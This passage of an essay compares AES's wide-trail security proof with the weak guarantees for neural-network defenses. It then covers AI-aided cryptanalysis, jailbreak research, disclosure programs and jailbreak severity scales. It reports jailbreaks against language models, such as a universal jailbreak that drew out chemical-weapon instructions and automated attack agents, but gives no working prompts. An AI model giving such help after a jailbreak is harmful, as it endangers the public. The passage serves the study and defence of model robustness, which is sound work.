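The designers chose an S-box for which any given input difference leads to any given output difference for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs. Each active S-box therefore contributes a factor of at most 4/256, or 2^−6, to the probability. In *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, Daemen and Rijmen (2001) proved a general theorem that guarantees at least 25 active S-boxes over any four rounds of AES.

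The proof relies on a property of the mixing step. Call a byte active if it differs between the two messages, and a column active if it contains an active byte. If an active column has one active byte before mixing, it has four afterwards. If it has two before, it has at least three afterwards. The total before and after is always at least five. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Take any column that is active at the start of round 2. It came out of the mixing in round 1, so it accounts for at least five active bytes in rounds 1 and 2 together. The same is true of rounds 3 and 4 for any column that is active at the start of round 4.
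2. Now take an active column in the mixing step of round 2. Its active bytes before and after mixing again total at least five. The ones before mixing came from different columns, and the ones after mixing move to different columns in round 3. So the number of active columns at the start of round 2, plus the number at the start of round 4, is at least five.
3. There are at least five such columns, and each accounts for at least five active bytes. Every active byte means an active S-box, which makes at least 25.

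Any single trail over four rounds therefore has a probability of at most

$$(2^{-6})^{25} = 2^{-150} .$$

Only 2^127 different pairs of messages have a given difference. An attacker who tried all of them would expect at most 2^−23 pairs to follow a particular trail, so for most keys none would. The designers could show this without running an attack, and the argument applies to trails that nobody has thought of.

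### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies to single trails. An attacker cares only about the first and last differences, and many trails can connect the same two. Their probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{first} \to \text{last}) = \sum_{\text{trails}} P(\text{trail}) .$$

Daemen and Rijmen argue that an attacker could hardly take advantage of this, because the trails that message pairs follow depend on the secret key. But trails sometimes cluster, which makes certain differences more likely than this argument assumes. Daemen and Rijmen left open whether this happens in ciphers like theirs, and they write that their strategy "doesn't result in a proof of security".

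The bound also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. When Daemen, Knudsen and Rijmen introduced Square, the predecessor of AES, they published an attack that exploits its structure. The attack follows sets of 256 messages instead of pairs, so a limit on the probability of trails doesn't stop it. It also works on up to six rounds of AES, so the designers added four more as a margin, for a total of ten with a 128-bit key.

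A 2026 attack on AES shows how the margin works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to improve an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the new attack covers seven of the ten rounds and is 200 to 800 times as fast as an existing one because it removes a guessing step. It still needs an impractical number of chosen messages. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson sees no threat to AES and thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the attack it found.

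The improvement came from modifying a known attack, which is also what the Claudini agents did. The agents' attack had a 100% success rate against a model trained to resist such attacks, but the full cipher remained secure. Better tools alone can't explain the difference, because the tools improved in both cases.

Even a perfect cipher can fail if programmers use it incorrectly. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had earlier found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. The bound for AES covers the mathematics of the cipher, not mistakes in its use.

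### What ciphers have that neural networks lack

Designers can specify completely what a cipher should do. The person with the key must get the message back, and nobody else should be able to find the key faster than by trying every possibility. For image classifiers, the perturbation budget makes the specification nearly as exact, but for jailbreaks, no formula defines harm precisely enough to use in a proof.

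A cipher also has a small, repeated structure. AES uses the same S-box at all 16 positions in every round, and the S-box has only 256 entries. A designer can check all 65,536 combinations of input and output difference, then reason about how differences spread from byte to byte. Neural networks repeat the same types of layer, but training gives each layer different weights. A fact about one layer may not hold for the next, or for the same layer after further training.

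More importantly, the designers of AES chose its S-box for how well it resists attack in the worst case. Training adjusts a network's parameters mainly to improve average performance on examples. Adversarial training aims to improve worst-case performance, but nobody knows in advance how robust the resulting network will be.

Cryptographers also agree on how to measure an attack. They count the messages, computing steps and memory it needs and compare these with what trying every key would need, so even an impractical attack on seven rounds of a cipher can be compared precisely with other attacks. Robust accuracy is a similar measure for image classifiers, but research on jailbreaks has no measure of comparable quality.

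Of these conditions, structure probably matters most. Image classifiers come close to having an exact task and an agreed measure, but nobody has derived a limit on their failures from the way their parts fit together, as Daemen and Rijmen did for trails in AES. Claudini is further evidence. The programs had an exact target and an exact score, which was enough for the tools to improve quickly but did not produce a theory.

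The nearest counterpart in machine learning is certified robustness, a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's answer to a particular image. Carlini said in his 2022 talk that certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that surprised him most. Like the bound for AES, such a proof covers only one class of attacks, but it includes attacks in that class that nobody has tried. It applies to one image at a time, and it doesn't explain why the classifier fails on images without such a proof.

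### The case against the comparison

In the same talk, Carlini called AES "basically perfect" and complained that researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. This compares the best cipher with ordinary defenses, and many ciphers failed too. Biham and Shamir describe how, after somebody broke the four-round version of a cipher called FEAL, its designers released one with eight rounds. After attacks on that version appeared, they offered one with any even number of rounds. Defenses of image classifiers have followed a similar pattern. Adversarial training, which has also held up, would be a fairer comparison for AES.

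New cryptographic schemes still break, even when their designers start from a well-studied mathematical problem. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Mythos Preview found a previously unknown symmetry in its structure and used it to recover a key from HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, in under four hours. Aumasson says the attack is impractical against the stronger HAWK-512 but lowers its estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so the attack takes at most about a millionth of the intended effort.

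Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions and identified two recurring causes. In some constructions, a public calculation or the way the input was written exposed a relationship that should have stayed hidden. In others, the designers had based their analysis on a different probability distribution from the one they claimed. The mistakes were in what the designers had built on top of hard mathematical problems, and the attacks did not break the problems themselves. Each result included an exact example of the failure and a control to show its cause. Agents can therefore help to build explanations as well as tools, at least when a failure is this easy to define and check.

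The theory of ciphers is also less unified than the example of AES suggests. Aumasson complains that too many papers on attacks use their own notation and terminology for what is fundamentally the same thing. The bound for AES covers only one class of attack on one family of designs. Machine learning has similarly narrow results, such as the account of linear spam filters and the formula that predicts attacks on toy networks with superposition.

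Another objection is that cryptographers have studied DES and its successors for about fifty years, while attackers have seriously studied deep networks only since 2013. The public did not learn about differential cryptanalysis until more than a decade after DES became a standard. If neural networks had stayed the same for as long as DES did, researchers might understand their failures better by now.

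These objections show that the gap is narrower than Carlini's remark implies, but a deeper difference between the two problems remains. A cipher should spread every change to a message as widely and unpredictably as possible, whereas a classifier has to ignore some changes to a picture and respond to others, depending on what the picture means to people. Cryptographers can therefore strengthen a cipher by scrambling more, without considering the message's meaning. Doubling the number of rounds from four to eight doubles the work of encryption but lowers the bound on a trail's probability from 2^−150 to 2^−300. No known method makes a neural network so much more robust for so little extra computing. Gains in robust accuracy since 2017 have been far smaller and have required vastly more training images.

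Designers of AI systems can still borrow part of the approach. Daemen and Rijmen built a new cipher from parts simple enough to reason about, rather than explaining an existing cipher and then repairing it. Systems that limit what a deceived model can do follow the same principle, because their guarantee comes from ordinary software around the model.

Cryptographers also found a use for failed attacks. Daemen and colleagues wrote that confidence in a cipher must come from its resistance to attack under intense public scrutiny, and they discouraged anyone from using their cipher Square for sensitive purposes until it had undergone such scrutiny. Failed attacks are evidence of security only if the attackers had good tools and tried hard. Nobody has yet tried that hard to break most neural network defenses, but agents like those in Claudini now make doing so much less work.

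## Why mistakes recur and which research practices build knowledge

By early 2020, researchers had known for two years how gradient masking makes a defense look better than it is. Yet when Carlini and three colleagues broke thirteen more defenses of image classifiers, gradient masking kept turning up. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was most worried that the defenses' creators knew about the problem and argued at length that they had avoided it, but were wrong every time. He gave three causes: testing a defense properly is hard, few reviewers can tell whether it has been tested properly, and researchers gain nothing by breaking their own work.

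### The three causes since 2020

By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen teams had designed an attack on their own defense, but the attacks were too weak. The teams could also draw on Carlini's (2018) *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which he and others soon expanded into a paper with 20 pages of guidance. Testing is still difficult. The twelve language model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had mostly faced only static tests or a general-purpose attack. Experts make mistakes too. For example, the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a coding error.

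Carlini estimated that each of the three leading machine learning conferences received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses. Suppose a conference receives 75, assigns three reviewers to each, and half of all reviewers can spot a bad evaluation. About nine of the papers, or one in eight, would then have no reviewer able to spot one. Nobody seems to have repeated Carlini's estimate. But his list of papers on adversarial examples grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2025, so the shortage of qualified reviewers has probably got worse unless the number of experts grew as quickly.

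Publishing incentives discourage researchers from testing their own defenses thoroughly. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini thought researchers with limited time spent it on other work, and he did not accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly. He also blamed reviewers for rejecting defenses that claimed to work only against a restricted attacker, which pushed researchers to make sweeping claims that were almost always false.

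Later evidence on incentives comes mostly from companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria. Developers have a reason to play down successful attacks because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers. Written records of a risk might also help people who later sue the developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

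Both men have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. One unanswered email can't establish a motive. Their comparison of two programs at Anthropic is better evidence. People who report jailbreaks related to chemical or biological weapons have to be accepted into a program and promise secrecy, while anyone can report a cyberattack jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and later publish it. Anthropic set up the more open program after the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak of this kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains why the programs differ.

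It is still unclear how much incentives and the difficulty of testing each contribute to recurring mistakes. One could find out by paying researchers to break their own defenses before publication. They would find many of the failures that other people now find later if incentives are the main problem, but few if the main problem is the difficulty of testing.

### The argument that language models made things worse

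Rando and colleagues think the prospects have worsened since then. Researchers spent a decade on image classifiers, where the problem was easy to state, and still haven't solved it. Problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may produce little. Rando and colleagues examined six research areas, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found it hard to say what counts as success in any of them.

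Their clearest example of a definition that stopped working is unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model. The original task was to remove the influence of one training example, so that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one trained without it. Exact solutions exist for small classifiers. But developers of language models want to remove a whole topic, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping related knowledge of ordinary virology. No particular set of training examples separates the two.

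Attackers can also now have powers that were pointless to study before, such as the ability to retrain the model. Anyone allowed to retrain an image classifier could make it inaccurate, so doing so showed little. But retraining a language model to stop refusing is a serious attack, because the attacker ends up with a useful model. Other attacks require almost no power. A user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage, which produces harmful text without revealing any new weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

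Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems look harder because researchers have turned to real ones. Researchers could have simplified jailbreaks, for instance by allowing only a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers with as much freedom as real ones. This argument is convincing when success is easy to recognise, as with a prompt injection that makes an assistant send an email. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, because studying a realistic attacker doesn't help anyone decide whether an answer was harmful.

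The claim that the problems are harder to solve depends on how defenders find attacks. Adversarial training needs strong new attacks at every step. Image researchers can compute these, but defenders of language models often have to train on attacks they already know. Models designed to resist retraining are even harder to test, because the attacker searches over the model's parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input.

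Some researchers hope to get around this by finding directions in a model's internal activity that signal harmful behaviour, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues answer that similar methods once detected adversarial images, until new attacks beat them. They see little hope of basing defenses on firm principles. That seems too pessimistic about prompt injection, since CaMeL's guarantee needs neither a definition of harm nor a limit on the attacker's text. The attack programs from Claudini have also made automatic search for attacks much stronger for anyone with access to the model's parameters, including its developer, so training on fresh attacks may become more practical.

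Defenses are harder to evaluate for language models partly because a defense can make a model safe but useless by causing it to refuse everything. One accuracy figure can measure an image classifier's usefulness, but people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks. Critics of the argument reply that newer models are measurably harder to attack, even if the measurements are flawed. They can cite the UK AI Security Institute, which measured a 40-fold increase in the effort an attack requires. In Gray Swan's November 2026 test of requests for help with chemical weapons, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

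Newer models are not always safer. Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak written for its predecessor. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they distinguish making failures rarer from preventing the worst ones. A 1.4% success rate describes an average attempt, and a determined attacker can make many. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks worked reliably on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that somebody found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. There is now considerable evidence of progress against ordinary attacks, but the pessimists are still right about the strongest ones.

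Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for scientific work. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the broader problems. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can limit what a deceived model is able to do without making the model impossible to deceive. The argument also holds only if real attackers exploit the weaknesses that formal problems describe, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether they do.

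### Toy problems and real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defenses mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. One of these critics was Goodfellow, whose linear explanation had helped to start the subject. They asked anyone who claims a security purpose to give at least one realistic example of an attacker bound by the paper's rules. They distinguished five kinds of attacker by what each may submit:

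- a given input with changes that nobody can notice
- a given input with visible changes that preserve its content
- any input that would look real to a person
- any input with the required content, such as malware that still works
- anything at all.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match may have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they put up with cropping or a recording of a television screen. Pirates can therefore make changes that are easy to see, and in practice they do. A defense tested only against invisible changes may do nothing to stop them.

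Gilmer and colleagues also asked who moves first. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples and learn to detect them. If the defender moves first, attackers can search for inputs the detector misses. Many detectors worked only under the first set of rules, and Carlini and Wagner broke them under the second. Gilmer and colleagues thought stating the rules clearly might have prevented this cycle.

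Later researchers also doubted that attackers behave as papers assume. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people from industry and could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients.

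*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors are far less practical than simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. Outsiders don't have the detector's gradients and usually can't query it. They also can't freely change each measurement it uses, because the measurements depend on one another. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks and finds that some would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.

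Attackers rarely publish their methods, so not finding one who uses gradients is weak evidence that none do. For jailbreaks, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Whatever its other problems, research on language models concerns attacks that criminals want to carry out.

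People who value the pixel problem answer that resisting tiny changes is a minimum requirement, since an attacker with more freedom can still make tiny changes. This reasoning is correct, but it matters for security only if attackers find the worst case. A filter that catches every cropped and refilmed broadcast is good enough if no pirate computes the tiny change that would get past it.

A better argument for studying the pixel problem is how much people have learned from it. Everyone uses the same budget, so the rise in the best robust accuracy on CIFAR10 since 2017 is meaningful. Nearly all the well-tested explanations of adversarial examples also come from experiments on small images. This argument is compatible with the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues, which covered only work with a security motive. They recommended presenting future research as a contribution to core machine learning,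 alongside new and more realistic threat models, in closing lines that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted.

In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to work on real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. His reasons were partly scientific, because attacking real systems exposes the limits of existing tools. For example, someone attacking a content filter gets few queries and doesn't know how the system processes an image. A simplified problem may leave out such constraints, so the choice between a realistic problem and a simplified one depends on what researchers want to learn.

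### What later researchers reused

One way to compare kinds of research is by what later researchers took from them. By that measure, breaking many defenses through a shared flaw has been very productive. Athalye and colleagues published ways around masked gradients in 2018, and others were still using them years later against MeanSparse, diffusion purifiers and Ensemble Everything Everywhere. But knowing what hid a network's failures doesn't explain why the network fails.

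Experiments that change a suspected cause can show why models fail. At least four teams repeated, modified or re-examined the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all looked mislabelled. Together, they measured how much of the result came from visible cues, found a way to make attacks that avoid useful features, and showed that the effect also occurs in medical images. Such experiments don't by themselves produce a working defense, and they require control over training, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

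Formal guarantees should last longest, because no new attack can overturn a correct proof. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests for roughly this reason, and later work on CaMeL could concentrate on its rules and programming language. But a guarantee gives no protection outside its assumptions, and CaMeL's doesn't cover jailbreaks.

Researchers use some standard test suites far more than others. They have run AutoAttack on many defenses, and RobustBench still ranks models by it. Most safety benchmarks for language models are used less. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers who report safety results tend to use a few benchmarks of their own choosing, which makes their models hard to compare.

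New test suites keep appearing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public tests with a new test of refusals under common attack techniques. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, lists fully auditable and reproducible attack code among the priorities for its jailbreak benchmark, so that others can check the test items and regenerate them. A bad score on these suites, as on any static test, is more informative than a good one.

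A single new attack usually contributes little, but a large collection can be valuable. FAR.AI built its tests mostly from techniques that other people had published, and the Claudini agents relied heavily on a library of earlier methods implemented as working code. An attack recorded only as a screenshot is much harder to build on. Even a large, well-organized library doesn't explain why any of its attacks work.

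Reuse is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it favours tools, which people can run without understanding the models those tools break. Using an explanation takes more thought. Reuse also favours well-known papers, so a good experiment that few people read will look less useful than it is. But a result that nobody can rerun or extend is unlikely to lead to an explanation.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

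People who report jailbreaks also lack a common severity scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its rating scheme, which Ferreira says follows the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Earlier, in July, Anthropic had published a more detailed draft for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Resilient Cyber calls the idea unoriginal but considers it significant that leading AI developers have reached the same conclusion software security specialists reached years ago.

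Anthropic's draft awards points on four scales:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level represents a risk several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores would be. Graders may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

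In Anthropic's own example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have received a higher severity level. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak gets level 0, although the model does the same thing. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a fall in severity levels over the years would not be evidence that models had become more robust, because attackers' other tools might have improved instead.

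Rival scales can also disagree completely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of 10:

$$J = 10\,(0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F) .$$

Here $V$ is the share of vendors affected, $M$ is the share of models affected, $R$ is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt the technique to, and $F$ is the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%.

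A jailbreak could work perfectly on every model and subject but only produce cyberattack advice that any attacker could already get elsewhere. It would score 10 on 0DIN's scale and level 0 on Anthropic's. Another could work on only one subject and one model from one of the five vendors, but produce perfect answers that even experts could not get elsewhere. With $V$ = 0.2, $M$ = 0.1, $R$ = 0 and $F$ = 1, it would score 3.65 on 0DIN's scale but get full points for capability gain under Anthropic's draft.

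A shared scale would remove this kind of disagreement, but the results would still be only partly comparable. Two jailbreaks can reach the same total in different ways, for example with 2 points for capability gain and 1 for breadth, or the reverse. Graders also have to judge what counts as expert help. Companies could check how much these judgments vary by having independent experts grade the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If the grades agreed, a level 3 from one company would mean the same as a level 3 from another.

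Even then, the scale would mainly sort jailbreaks by how urgently someone should fix them. To compare the defenses of two models, researchers need to know how hard people tried to break each one, because a company whose models nobody has tested will have no severe jailbreaks on record. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a jailbreak are better for this purpose, because the researchers attacked all four models with the same tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. These figures would change, however, if the attacker used better tools.

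### Secret models and withheld attacks

Replicating a jailbreak requires the model it worked on. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it, and that a product may include undisclosed filters. If an attack later fails, researchers can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has fixed the weakness. They also can't tell whether an improvement came from the model or from a new filter. Outsiders can therefore find new failures in these products but find it very hard to test explanations for them.

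Sometimes even the model's identity is secret. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had published results for five language models without naming them. They also complained that nobody else could confirm the results of pre-release tests that outside organisations ran for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Researchers who find jailbreaks may have to keep them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses that the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report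 such jailbreaks, and some publish theirs on social media instead.

Testers have good reasons to withhold attacks. A working jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm before anyone fixes the model, and developers can train on published test items until the test is worthless. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Readers therefore have to trust the testers, much as they previously had to trust the developers.

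Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise already used in software security. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe a jailbreak in general terms once the company had fixed it or a set period had passed. An independent organisation would receive the reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and publish statistics. A center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI systems to that center, though the tool works only if developers cooperate.

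A general description would let other researchers learn what kind of weakness somebody had found, but they would need the prompts to replicate the result. The independent organisation could solve this by keeping the prompts and rerunning them for researchers on stored versions of the model. Companies would have to provide those versions, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't ask for that.

Models with published parameters avoid many of these difficulties, because anyone can keep an exact copy and look inside it. This is probably why several studies that try to explain jailbreaks use Llama-2-7B-Chat. The drawback is that researchers can check one another's explanations of an old, small model but not of the products people now use.

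The Frontier Model Forum runs a system through which its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information about threats. This can help them protect their models without helping anyone else. IBM's secrecy about differential cryptanalysis similarly left other designers publishing ciphers that the attack could break.
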